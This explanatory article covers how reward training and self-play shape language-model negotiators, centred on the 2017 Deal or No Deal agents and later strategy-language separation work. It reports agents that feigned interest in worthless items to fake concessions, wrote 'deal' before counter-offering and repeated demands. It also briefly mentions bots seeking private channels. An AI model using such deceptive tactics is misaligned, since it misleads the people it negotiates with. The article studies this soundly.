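# Training language-model negotiators by self-play and AI feedback, and the demands they learn to make

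## How bargaining rewards shape what an agent demands

A negotiating agent is a program that bargains on someone's behalf. Since 2017, researchers have built such agents from language models, so the agents can bargain in ordinary written conversation with people or with one another. Negotiation suits this research because talks end either in a deal on certain terms or in no deal, and a few lines of code can score either outcome.

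That number can serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent plays many negotiations, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) to make choices that led to higher rewards more likely. In bargaining, which choices those are depends heavily on the partner. Supervised fine-tuning, which often comes first, trains the model to imitate example negotiations, so the model also picks up their habits, including any readiness to give way.

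### Two tasks and four measures

In the first of two common tasks, the players divide a set of items. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) uses a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls that both players can see. Each player has private point values that make the whole pool worth 10. The players exchange messages, then separately record the division they think they agreed on. If the two records conflict, or the talks end without agreement, both score zero.

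Because the players value the items differently, some divisions are better for both sides than others. Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. Ann values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing. Ben values the book at 1, the hats at nothing and each ball at 3. A compromise that gives Ann the book, one hat and one ball scores 7 for her and 6 for Ben. If she swaps her ball for his hat, they score 10 and 9. This division is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither score can rise unless the other falls. Ben would still gain by taking the book, which would raise his score to 10 and lower Ann's to 6. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, call the game semi-competitive because the players' aims conflict but neither scores anything without the other's agreement.

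The second task is haggling over one price. Each side has a reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept, and usually the other side cannot see it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, give the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00. Any price between the two leaves both better off than walking away. The $1.00 gap is the surplus, and the agreed price divides it.

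Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. If the buyer's reservation price is *b*, the seller's is *s* and the agreed price is *p*, the surplus is *b* − *s*. The buyer's share of the surplus is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*), the seller's is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*), and the shares sum to one. Rice at $1.70 gives the seller 70 percent of the surplus and the buyer 30 percent. The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. It counts bad agreements as well as good ones, so a high rate is desirable only when a surplus exists. The two sides should not reach a deal if the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum.

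Surplus share is measured only over negotiations that end in a deal, so an agent can raise it while closing fewer deals. The reward therefore has to account for both share and deal rate. In training, Miceli-Barone and colleagues reward the agent with its share of the surplus if it makes a deal and zero if it does not. Its average reward is its deal rate multiplied by its average share in the deals it closes. A higher opening demand, the first price or division that an agent asks for, tends to raise the share and lower the deal rate, by amounts that depend on the partner.

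### The Nash demand game

The Nash demand game, a much older model that goes back to *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), represents the conflict in bargaining without the conversation. Two players each name a share of a fixed total, say 10, without seeing the other's choice. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both players receive what they asked for. If they add up to more, both receive nothing.

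The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies that are best responses to one another, so that no player gains by changing strategy alone. In an exact division of 10, such as 7 and 3, the first player gets nothing by asking for more than 7, because the demands then total more than 10, and receives less by asking for less. The same reasoning applies to the player with 3, and to other splits such as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. Every exact division is therefore an equilibrium, and if players can demand any fraction, there are infinitely many. It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand the full 10 and get nothing, because any positive demand by one player, added to the other's 10, would still exceed the total.

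So predicting the division that two learners will reach requires an assumption beyond the rules of the game. Nash added a little uncertainty about which divisions are feasible. As that uncertainty shrinks, the outcome approaches the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains, which for the rice is a price of $1.50. Other assumptions lead to different divisions. In the evolutionary model of *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017), the division a population eventually reaches depends on the rule its members use to revise their choices, and one such rule produces a division that does not appear in the standard bargaining theories.

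When the same players meet repeatedly, past rounds also affect what they demand. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) models an opponent whose last demand was half the total or less. The opponent asks for more next time if the two demands were compatible, and stays close to its previous demand if they weren't. Reward training can similarly lead an agent to demand more after a success.

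### Who sits on the other side during training

Researchers have mostly trained negotiating agents either against a fixed partner or jointly with another learner. A fixed partner's weights do not change while the agent learns, so the agent moves towards whatever demand earns the most from that partner. In joint training, both negotiators are updated at the same time, so each adapts to a partner that is also changing. If one happens to start demanding 8 out of 10 and sticks to it, the other earns 2 by giving way and nothing by resisting, so training teaches it to give way. If the other had made that demand first, the same procedure could have produced the opposite division.

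Self-play means training a model on negotiations between copies or versions of itself, and it can involve either arrangement. The model can bargain with a frozen earlier version of itself, which is a fixed partner, or its current version can play both roles, which makes the training joint. Lewis and colleagues use the term for reinforcement learning in which only one of the two agents was learning.

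Much of self-play's reputation comes from chess, Go and two-player poker. These games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium strategy earns at least its expected value against any opponent, including an unfamiliar one, a property that *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) calls "unbeatability". To see why, suppose both players follow equilibrium strategies and one switches to another strategy to hurt the other. If the attack succeeded, it would raise the attacker's own payoff, because the game is zero-sum. But no player at an equilibrium can gain by switching alone, so the attack must fail.

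Self-play can approach such a strategy, but the learner may cycle along the way. In rock-paper-scissors, it may move from rock to paper to scissors and back as it tries to beat its own copy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns of such cycles in games where players cannot see everything. The average of all the strategies played during training has a firmer guarantee. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), that average converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if the learners use "no-regret" methods, whose average shortfall against the best single strategy in hindsight shrinks towards zero. Some error can remain when a neural network approximates the calculation.

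The argument fails for bargaining because the agent's loss is no longer the partner's gain. A partner who demands 9 when the agent asks for 5 hurts them both. Playing an equilibrium strategy therefore does not guarantee the agent protection from a partner who is stubborn, mistaken or used to different terms. A strategy built for the worst case is useless in the demand game, since any positive demand fails against a partner who wants everything, and the most a player can guarantee is zero.

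Equilibria are also not interchangeable in bargaining. *Student of Games* (2021) describes how, in a two-player zero-sum game, the players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. When two players bargain over 10 points, the divisions 7–3 and 3–7 can both be equilibria, with each player's strategy optimal against the other's. But if each player brings the strategy that gave it 7, the demands total 14 and both get nothing. If each brings the strategy that gave it 3, they leave 4 points unclaimed.

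The reward alone can determine whether a task is zero-sum. Liao and colleagues pay each player its own score plus λ times the other player's score. At λ = −1, the item-division game is zero-sum because the two rewards always sum to zero, even when the talks fail and both are zero. At λ = 0, the ordinary version, failed talks destroy points that the players could have shared, so the guarantee for zero-sum games no longer applies.

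### A soft partner and a firm one

This example, with invented numbers, shows how an agent can learn the demand that maximizes its expected reward and still bargain badly. The agent asks for 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 points out of 10, and its partner accepts or refuses. If the partner refuses, both get nothing. The agent's expected reward is its demand multiplied by the probability that the partner accepts.

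| Demand | Soft partner accepts | Expected reward | Firm partner accepts | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 0.85 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 6.3 | 0.60 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

Suppose the agent trains with the soft partner and begins by trying all five demands equally often, averaging 5.58 points. Demands of 6, 7 and 8 earn more than that, so reinforcement learning makes them more frequent, while 5 and 9 become rarer. With enough training the agent settles on 8, which earns 6.4 points on average. The partner refuses this demand one time in five, but the extra points when it accepts more than make up for the refusals.

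Now the same agent meets the firm partner. The best demand here is 6, which would earn the agent 5.1 points on average, but it still asks for 8 and earns only 2.8. Its deal rate falls from 80 percent to 35 percent. Anyone who looked only at the completed deals would miss this loss, because the agent still takes 80 percent of the total in each of them. The firm partner also does worse, averaging 0.7 points instead of the 3.4 it would average if the agent asked for 6.

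MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, measure this kind of exposure as "vulnerability", the payoff a strategy earns with its training partners minus the worst payoff it could earn with a given set of new ones. The agent that asks for 8 earns 6.4 points with the soft partner it trained with and 2.8 with the firm one, so its vulnerability is 3.6. An agent that trained with the firm partner and asks for 6 isn't exposed in this way, because it earns 5.7 with the soft partner, more than it earned in training. In the last step of training with the soft partner, raising the demand from 7 to 8 adds 0.1 points with that partner but loses 1.4 with the firm one.

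Real negotiations usually allow more than one offer, and an agent that opens at 8 and drops to 6 after a refusal would lose much less. But the agent has to learn to lower its demand, and it gets little practice with a partner who accepts 8 four times out of five. Training with varied partners would help more. If half the training partners were soft and half firm, the best single demand would be 6, which would earn 5.4 on average.

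### Three ways training can change a negotiator

The most direct effect of bargaining rewards is that the agent demands more. This is an improvement with the soft partner, where an agent that used to settle for 5 could have got more. It becomes a problem when the agent makes the same demand of a partner who will refuse it. A higher surplus share is therefore hard to interpret without the deal rate, and both are hard to interpret without knowing who the partner was.

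Training can also produce private conventions, ways of dividing or signalling that work only because both sides expect them. Two copies might learn to treat a first offer of 7 as final, or always let the seller have the larger part. MacQueen and Wright explain how learners can coordinate through their shared history of play, which acts as a common signal, like a traffic light for drivers at a crossing. A newcomer doesn't have that history. The usual check is cross-play, which pairs an agent with partners from other training runs, other models or people. Self-play scores cannot replace cross-play because they describe a model facing its own copy, and *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deployments mix models.

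Language drift is the movement of an agent's wording away from ordinary human usage. The rewards described above depend only on the terms of a deal, so any wording that secures the same terms earns the same reward, whether or not it is clear English. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes an extreme case, in which an agent that learned a cooperative game with free communication by self-play, without human data, would almost certainly not end up using English. A model that starts from human text begins closer to ordinary usage, but it can still drift. Lewis and colleagues kept one of their two agents fixed because the dialogue diverged from human language when they updated both.

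## 2017: the Deal or No Deal agents

Before 2017, the few programs that negotiated in ordinary language translated each message into a logical formula and then chose the next type of move. Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology trained a single neural network to handle the whole exchange, from reading a message to writing the reply. They first taught it to imitate people and then rewarded it for the points it won. The rewards greatly raised its score against a simulated partner but not against people, largely because of how the simulated partner behaved.

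### The human conversations

The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to bargain in pairs over books, hats and balls. Every item was worth something to at least one player, and some were worth something to both, so the two could never both score the full 10 points. After ten turns, the players could end the talks without a deal.

This produced 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios, each a pool of items with two sets of values. The researchers set aside 252 scenarios for testing. Dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, and 80.1 percent of the pairs reached agreement. The average score was 6.0.

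In one dialogue that Lewis and colleagues reproduce, two players divide three books, two hats and a ball. The first player values a hat at 3 and everything else at 1. The second values a book or the ball at 2 and a hat at 1. The first asks for all the books and hats, the second asks for the ball and one book, and the first agrees. The first player scores 8 and the second scores 4.

### Learning to imitate people

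The researchers turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side. Each example began with six numbers, the count and value of each type of item. The conversation followed, with markers separating the words this player wrote from the words it read, and the agreed division came last.

The model was a recurrent neural network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a set of numbers that summarizes what it has read so far. From that summary and the six opening numbers, it gave a probability to every possible next word. A second part of the network read the finished conversation and predicted who got which items. Training adjusted the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

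loss = −Σ log *p*(next word) − 0.5 × Σ log *p*(item allocation)

The first sum falls as the network gives more probability to the words that people wrote, and the second falls as it gets better at predicting their deals. The network was trained on the words of both players, so it could also predict what a partner would write next. It learned English only from these conversations about books, hats and balls.

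The resulting agent wrote fluently but conceded too easily. Lewis's slides for a talk about the work, *Deal of No Deal?*, illustrate the problem with an exchange in which the partner claims everything and the agent accepts. One cause is that there are only a few ways to write "yes" but many ways to write a counter-offer, so an acceptance can be the most likely single reply even when people usually make a counter-offer.

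The way the network picked its words probably made this worse. The researchers used a setting that in effect squares each word's probability and then rescales the results to sum to one, which favors words that were already likely. In an invented example, "deal" has a 40 percent chance of being the first word of a reply, and six words that would open a counter-offer have 10 percent each. Squaring and rescaling raises the chance of "deal" to 73 percent. The agent that learned from rewards then practiced against this same imitation model.

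### Rewarding the agent for its deals

In the second stage, agent A started as a copy of the imitation model and negotiated with agent B, another copy whose weights stayed fixed. After each conversation, the program worked out A's points and updated A with REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Each word that A had written received a weight:

*R*(*xₜ*) = γ^(*T* − *t*) × (*r* − μ)

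Here *r* is A's score in the finished negotiation and μ is the running average of its past scores. *T* is the length of the dialogue and *t* is the position of the word. The discount factor γ, which the researchers set to 0.95, gives more weight to words near the end. (The published definition also has a sum over A's words in front of this expression, and the term inside the sum is the weight for one word.) The update then moved A's weights in the direction

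Σ *R*(*xₜ*) × ∇ log *p*(*xₜ* | earlier words, *g*)

where *g* stands for the six opening numbers and the sum runs over A's own words. The symbol ∇ log *p* is the change in the weights that would most quickly make a word more likely. A positive *R* therefore makes the word more likely in similar circumstances, and a negative *R* makes it less likely.

Suppose A has been averaging 5 points and now scores 9. Its last word gets a weight of 4, and a word twenty places earlier gets about 1.4. If the talks fail, *r* is zero and the last word gets −5. Facebook said in announcing the research that the reward passes back through every word the agent produced. The calculation doesn't separate the words that won the deal from incidental ones, so only repetition over many conversations can distinguish them. The researchers used 4,086 simulated conversations.

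### Dialogue rollouts

The second way of raising the score was dialogue rollouts, a method of planning during the conversation that leaves the weights unchanged. When it is the agent's turn, the program works through four steps:

1. The network generates ten complete messages that it could send.
2. For each message, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both players' words.
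3. At the end of each simulation, it predicts the division and computes its own points. It multiplies those points by the probability it gives to that division, because the players earn nothing if their records of the deal conflict.
4. It averages the five results for each message and sends the message with the highest average.

That makes fifty simulated endings for every turn. Lewis and colleagues diagram an example with only two candidate replies, in which the partner has offered the agent one book and wants everything else. If the agent accepts, it gets 1 point in both simulated endings. If it insists on all three hats, it gets 9 points in one ending, where the partner gives in, and 6 in the other, where the partner offers two hats. The agent chooses to insist because that reply averages 7.5 points.

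Rollouts correct the imitation agent's tendency to accept too early, because the program now compares messages by the points they are likely to earn rather than how common they are. But these point estimates are only as accurate as the simulation. The network predicts that the partner will give in over the hats, and it was trained on the same conversations that produced an overly agreeable agent.

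### Scores against the imitation model

Lewis and colleagues compared four agents: plain imitation, imitation followed by reinforcement learning, imitation with rollouts, and reinforcement learning combined with rollouts. They first tested the agents against the imitation model, on scenarios that none of the agents had seen in training. Each pair of scores lists the agent's score first and its partner's second.

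| Agent | Average score | Score in agreed deals | Deal rate | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 / 5.5 | 6.2 / 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement | 7.1 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 / 5.1 | 7.9 / 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Reinforcement and rollouts | 8.3 / 4.2 | 8.8 / 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Both methods worked, and they worked better together. The agent trained with both averaged 8.3 points, up from 5.4, while its partner's average fell from 5.5 to 4.2. The agent became much more demanding and still closed more deals than before. Holding out carried no penalty with this partner, so training kept making the agent more demanding.

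### Scores against people

The researchers then had the agents negotiate with Mechanical Turk workers. They told the workers that their partners were human, and few seemed to notice that they weren't.

| Agent | Average score | Score in agreed deals | Deal rate | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 / 5.8 | 6.2 / 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement | 4.3 / 5.0 | 6.4 / 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
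| Rollouts | 5.2 / 5.4 | 7.1 / 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Reinforcement and rollouts | 4.6 / 4.2 | 8.0 / 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

The combined agent averaged 8.0 points in the deals it closed, compared with 6.2 for the imitation agent, but it reached agreement in only 57.2 percent of its conversations, compared with 76.5 percent. Over all conversations, with failures counted as zero, the combined agent averaged about 4.6 points (0.572 × 8.0) and the imitation agent about 4.7 (0.765 × 6.2). The combined agent's better terms therefore did not quite make up for the deals it lost. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, and a gap of 0.1 may well be chance. The figures do rule out a gain anywhere near the 2.9 points that the same agent made against the imitation model.

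People did worse with it as well. Their average fell from 5.8 points to 4.2, and the total for the two sides fell from 10.5 to 8.8. (Multiplying the people's 7.1 points in agreed deals by the deal rate gives 4.1, not 4.2, but this small mismatch doesn't affect the comparison.) Lewis's slides show the same average scores. The slides use the title under which Lewis and colleagues published the work at the EMNLP conference in September 2017, which differs by one word from the June version's title.

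Comparing the four agents also separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of rollouts. Against the imitation model, reinforcement learning raised the average score by 1.7 points without rollouts and by 1.0 with them. Against people, it lowered the score from 4.7 to 4.3 without rollouts and from 5.2 to 4.6 with them, and the deal rate fell by 9 and 15 percentage points respectively. Only the agent that used rollouts without reinforcement learning scored higher with people than the plain imitation agent did. Most of its 0.5-point gain came from the people it negotiated with, whose average fell by 0.4, from 5.8 to 5.4.

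One of Lewis and colleagues' main claims is that their reinforcement-trained agents outperformed the supervised ones in negotiations with people. The reinforcement-trained agents did earn more points in completed deals and did better relative to their partners, and the combined agent was the only one of the four that outscored the people it faced. But they did not score higher on average when failed negotiations were counted as zero, which is how the training reward counted them. In its announcement, Facebook went further, describing the best agent as a match for human negotiators and as one that keeps going until it succeeds. Yet 43 percent of that agent's conversations with people ended without agreement, compared with 20 percent among pairs of people in the original dataset.

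The high share of Pareto-optimal deals may also overstate the combined agent's skill. Of the deals it reached, 82.4 percent were Pareto-optimal, compared with 76.9 percent for human pairs. Some of this may be real skill at finding good trades, because the rollouts agent also did well and lost fewer deals. But an agent that insists on its favorite items will mostly reach agreement when the other person doesn't want those items much, which is also when a good deal for both is easiest to find. The percentage leaves out the harder cases that end without a deal.

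The workers' refusals are also an imprecise measure of how people bargain when more is at stake. Workers who supplied the dataset earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. If the test conversations paid the same, a worker lost at most 5 cents by walking away from an irritating partner, and may have done so sooner than a buyer who needs a car would.

### Habits that suited the simulated partner

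The combined agent's conversations with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, against 5.3 for the imitation agent. They were longer partly because the reward-driven agents tended to repeat the same demand every turn in slightly different words. In a dialogue from Lewis's slides, the agent writes "I will take the balls and hat" four times, while the person asks whether it is reading the messages and finally says there is no deal.

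Repeating a demand works against a partner that picks its replies by chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that the imitation model accepts a certain demand 30 percent of the time, whatever has gone before. An agent that makes the demand once gets a deal 30 percent of the time, but one that makes it up to four times gets a deal 76 percent of the time, because the chance of four refusals is only 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. The real model's replies did depend on the earlier conversation, but it had learned from people who mostly reached agreement within a few turns, and it could not grow resentful. A person who hears the same demand for the fourth time is usually less willing to accept it than at first. Lewis and colleagues found that people often preferred zero points to giving in to an uncompromising opponent, and they acknowledge that the simulated partner did not capture this well.

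Two such agents do no better with each other. *Deal or No Deal* trained its agent against a partner that gave way, so the agent had little reason to learn how to deal with one that didn't. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), a later study of how an agent's personality affects its negotiations with people, shows a conversation between two copies of an agent trained by the same standard method. Both keep asking for what they want, and neither looks for a compromise. *IB-RL* (2026), which used the same game with large language models, addresses the problem in its prompt by instructing the agent to compromise when progress stalls and reminding it that a moderate score is better than no deal.

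The agents also showed interest in worthless items and later gave them up as if this were a concession. Lewis and colleagues print one conversation in which two hats are worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball are worth nothing to it. The agent first offers the person the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refuses, the agent asks for just the hats and offers the rest. The person accepts, and the agent scores 10 points and the person 6.

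The authors call this deception and note that nobody designed it. People in the dataset were generally honest about what they wanted, so the imitation model rarely produces a false show of interest. Rollouts can still select one if the simulated conversations that follow it end well. They would tend to, because a partner that has learned from honest people will usually respond to a request for the books as if the agent valued them. It is less clear whether the agent represents its partner's beliefs at all. The transcript would look the same if the agent had simply opened by demanding nearly everything and then retreated to the two hats. The authors report numerous cases but give no count, and no test that would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the tactic worked on a real person here, unlike endless repetition.

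The agents also learned to open a message with "deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer. In the human conversations, such openings usually came at the very end, and the other player rarely kept bargaining after them. The researchers suggest that the network therefore learned to predict acceptance after any message that began this way, whatever the rest of it contained. The simulated partner had learned the same pattern, so the tactic could work in training and in rollouts. People, however, read the whole message and found it frustrating. In an example from Lewis, a person wants to keep the hats and balls and give the agent a book. The agent replies "OK" but then assigns the book to the person and the rest to itself, and the person responds with a row of capitalized NOs.

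### The "invented language" and the press

In some early experiments, the agents' English broke down. Lewis reproduces an exchange in which one agent writes "i can i i everything else" and the other replies "balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeated several more times. The fact-checking site Snopes quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explaining that there was no reward for sticking to English.

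A garbled message therefore earned the same reward as a clear one, provided that both agents recorded the same division. When a strange phrase occurred in a successful negotiation, REINFORCE made it more likely, along with every other word in that conversation. If both agents were learning, the partner could adjust to the new wording, so the phrase carried no penalty and could drift further. A partner with fixed weights can't adjust, so an agent that strays too far from the English of the human dialogues risks a confused reply or a conflicting record of the deal, either of which would lower its score.

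It is harder to tell whether the garbled messages amounted to a language. Batra compared them to human shorthand and gave the example of repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Lewis told Snopes that the agents had a simple language "in some sense". But the paper contains no test of whether a given repetition reliably stood for a given request, and the exchange in the slides trails off into a single "i" followed by a line of dots. Some of the repetition may have carried meaning, and some may have been noise that the reward did nothing to remove.

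In the summer of 2017, The Telegraph ran a headline saying that Facebook had shut down its robots after they invented their own language, and many reports suggested that the company had acted out of fear. Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and the project had not been shut down. The researchers had stopped certain experiments because they wanted agents that could talk to people, and had continued with other training methods. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity" in a post that Business Standard reported, and objected that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI.

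Kahn's Fortune article *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) revisits the episode and comes to the same conclusion. Kahn wrote it in response to a new alarm about bots on the social network Moltbook, some of which had appeared to ask for private channels. He points out that the Facebook agents drifted because rewards were changing their weights, whereas the models behind the Moltbook bots were no longer in training and were more likely repeating ideas from science fiction and human posts.

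### Two safeguards and what they preserved

One remedy was the fixed partner described above. As the other, Lewis and colleagues made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. This pulled the agent's word probabilities back towards what people had written.

Keeping the partner fixed stopped the two agents from drifting away from English together, but it also stopped the partner from learning to resist. Agent A could therefore exploit the same weaknesses throughout its training, and as a result it learned to make the hard demands that people later refused. The supervised updates did not have this side effect on the partner, but they pulled agent A towards human concessions as well as human wording.

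To see how far the model's language had moved from human language, the researchers measured perplexity on human messages from the test scenarios. Perplexity reflects how much probability a model gives, on average, to each word a person actually wrote, and a lower value means better prediction. It rose from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reinforcement learning, so the probability given to a typical human word fell from about 18.3 percent to 17.1 percent.

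The reward-trained network had thus become slightly worse at predicting what people said. That doesn't mean it wrote worse English, because the test scores only human sentences. According to the paper, a higher value can also reflect different decisions about what to offer. A network that has learned to refuse will assign a lower probability to a human's "ok, deal" even if its refusals are grammatical. Because both safeguards were in place, the small rise also doesn't show how much damage the reward would do by itself.

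Another measure supports the idea that these tests did not separate strategy from wording. The researchers had each agent rank 2,083 human messages and recorded where the message that the person really sent came in the list. Its average position was almost the same for imitation (522) and after reinforcement learning (518), but it fell to 844 with rollouts. The rollouts agent used the imitation model's weights unchanged, so the drop must reflect a different choice of what to say rather than a poorer knowledge of English.

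In self-play, 76 percent of the imitation model's messages appeared word for word in the training data. The researchers read the novel messages and judged nearly all of them fluent when taken one at a time.

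## 2018 to 2023: separating what to offer from how to say it

The Deal or No Deal agents used the same weights to decide what to ask for and to put the request into English, so rewarding the deal changed both. Over the next six years, researchers found several ways to reward the decision without changing the English. These methods mostly protected the wording, but they often left the agents just as stubborn, because the stubbornness came from the training partner. The agents began to compromise when researchers wrote concessions into the program by hand, or changed the partner or the reward.

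The networks in this work were tiny by current standards and learned English from a few thousand conversations. Their scores are now only of historical interest, but some of the ideas are still in use.

### When every word is an action

In reinforcement learning, an action is what the agent chooses at each step, which for the 2017 agents was the next word. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) count 2,719 different words in the human dialogues about books, hats and balls. Each player writes about 25 words per conversation on average. An agent therefore has to learn how to make about 25 choices among 2,719 words from a single number, the reward it receives at the end, although it makes only three or four decisions about what to propose.

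In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017), who worked on the first agents, call this an entanglement of strategy and language. An update that should teach the agent to hold out for the hats also changes how it builds sentences. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) describe the same problem in a game where one agent tells another which of two pictures to pick. The reward updates also change the language model, which then loses some of its ability to use ordinary English.

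Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) observe in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* that language drift affects both grammar and meaning. The most visible form is ungrammatical text, such as the garbled messages that appeared in 2017 when both agents were learning. Drift can also narrow the range of things an agent says while each sentence remains well formed. Three sentences made up 81.6 percent of the messages from one of He and colleagues' agents, which opened almost every conversation with "i can pick it up".

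The hardest form of drift to notice is a change of meaning, because the text still reads well. A grammar check would miss both this and the repetition. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) examines changes of meaning in a translation game. An extra reward for text to which a language model assigned high probability reduced the drift somewhat, but it did not make the words keep their intended meanings. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a recent example in which a small model trained on school mathematics by reinforcement learning confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. The 2017 agents did something similar when they wrote "deal" and then made a counter-offer.

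### Rewarding moves instead of words

He and colleagues split the agent into three parts. A parser uses hand-written rules to reduce the partner's message to a coarse dialogue act, a short code for the move it makes, such as propose(price=150). A manager reads the moves so far and chooses the next one from fewer than ten kinds of move and a limited set of rounded prices. A generator then retrieves a stored human message that made the same kind of move in a similar context, and inserts the new price. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so the agent can't learn to write broken English.

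The researchers tested this on the 2017 game and on a new dataset, CraigslistBargain, which contains 6,682 conversations between pairs of online workers about real advertisements. Both players saw the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50, 70 or 90 percent of it. The buyer could pay more than the target, so it was a goal rather than a reservation price. In one conversation, the seller lists a ten-year-old television at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer opens at $150, the seller counters with $245, and they settle on $225 with delivery.

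The reward was 1 for a deal at the agent's own target, which for a seller was the listing price. It fell linearly to zero at the midpoint between the two targets and was negative beyond it. The midpoint for the television is $233.50, so a price of $225 gives the buyer a reward of about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. If the talks failed, the agent received −1. Each agent trained for 5,000 conversations against a fixed partner that imitated people.

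Workers then negotiated with the agents or with one another and rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behavior. The utility column uses the reward scale and appears to cover only completed deals, since the average could not be 1.00 if it included the many failed negotiations.

| Negotiator on CraigslistBargain | Human-likeness | Utility | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
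| Person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% |
| Imitation, word by word | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
| Imitation, by moves | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Rewarded, word by word | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Rewarded, by moves | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |
| Imitation by moves, with a compromise rule | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |

Separating moves from words improved the agents' language. Of the agents trained with rewards, the one that chose moves scored 2.8 for human-likeness, and the one that chose words scored 1.7. The comparison slightly favors the agent that chose moves, because He and colleagues trained the word-by-word agent without the alternating supervised updates used in 2017. The rating may understate how fluent the language remained, since a worker could mark down a fluent partner for being unreasonable.

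The demands were as hard as before. The agent that chose moves got its full target whenever it closed a deal, but it closed one in only 22 percent of negotiations. Counting each failure as −1, as in training, its average score with people fell from about −0.11 before reinforcement learning to −0.56 afterwards. In the books, hats and balls game, the agent's average also fell, from 5.2 points to 3.3, and the person's fell from 5.0 to 2.3.

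He et al. blame the simulated partner, which, as in 2017, gave in to insistence more readily than people do. Fluent wording did not make the insistence more acceptable. Another of their agents, rewarded for keeping the conversation going, was bargaining for a fitness tracker listed at $60. It politely offered $36 four times, although the seller had said she would not go below $50, and the talks failed.

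In the last row of the table, a learned model still chose the kind of move, but a hand-written compromise rule set the price of any counter-offer halfway between the two sides' current proposals. With the television buyer at $150 and the seller at $245, the next offer would be $197.50. The agent's concessions came from this rule, not from reinforcement learning. It closed 75 percent of its deals on better terms than people got, and workers rated it the most human-like of the programs.

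### Letting the network find its own moves

Hand-written moves need new rules for every kind of negotiation. Yarats and Lewis instead had the network learn its own moves. For each pool of items, it learned 50 codes and assigned one to every message. The codes had to predict the partner's next message and the eventual deal, so messages with the same consequences tended to share a code even if their words differed. When the pool was two books, a hat and two balls, one code covered both "i want the hat" and a longer message that asked for the hat and offered everything else.

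One part of the finished agent uses the items' private values to pick a code. Another part turns the code into English without access to those values, so what it asks for has to come from the code. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the choice of code. The codes also improve rollouts, the simulated continuations that the 2017 agents used to compare possible messages. Those messages were often paraphrases of a single proposal, and generating each one from a different code makes them different proposals. Against a partner that did not plan ahead, this raised the agent's score from 7.81 to 8.41.

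Yarats and Lewis then collected 1,415 conversations with people, who rated their partner's language from 1 to 5. Reinforcement learning raised the new agent's score from 5.42 to 6.26 and lowered its language rating from 3.68 to 3.60. It raised the word-by-word agent's score from 5.30 to 6.01 and lowered its language rating from 3.56 to 3.52. People rated the new agent's language slightly higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but they did not notice much damage to either agent's language. The evidence that the codes protected the language comes from perplexity on human dialogues, which got much worse when reinforcement learning could change every weight.

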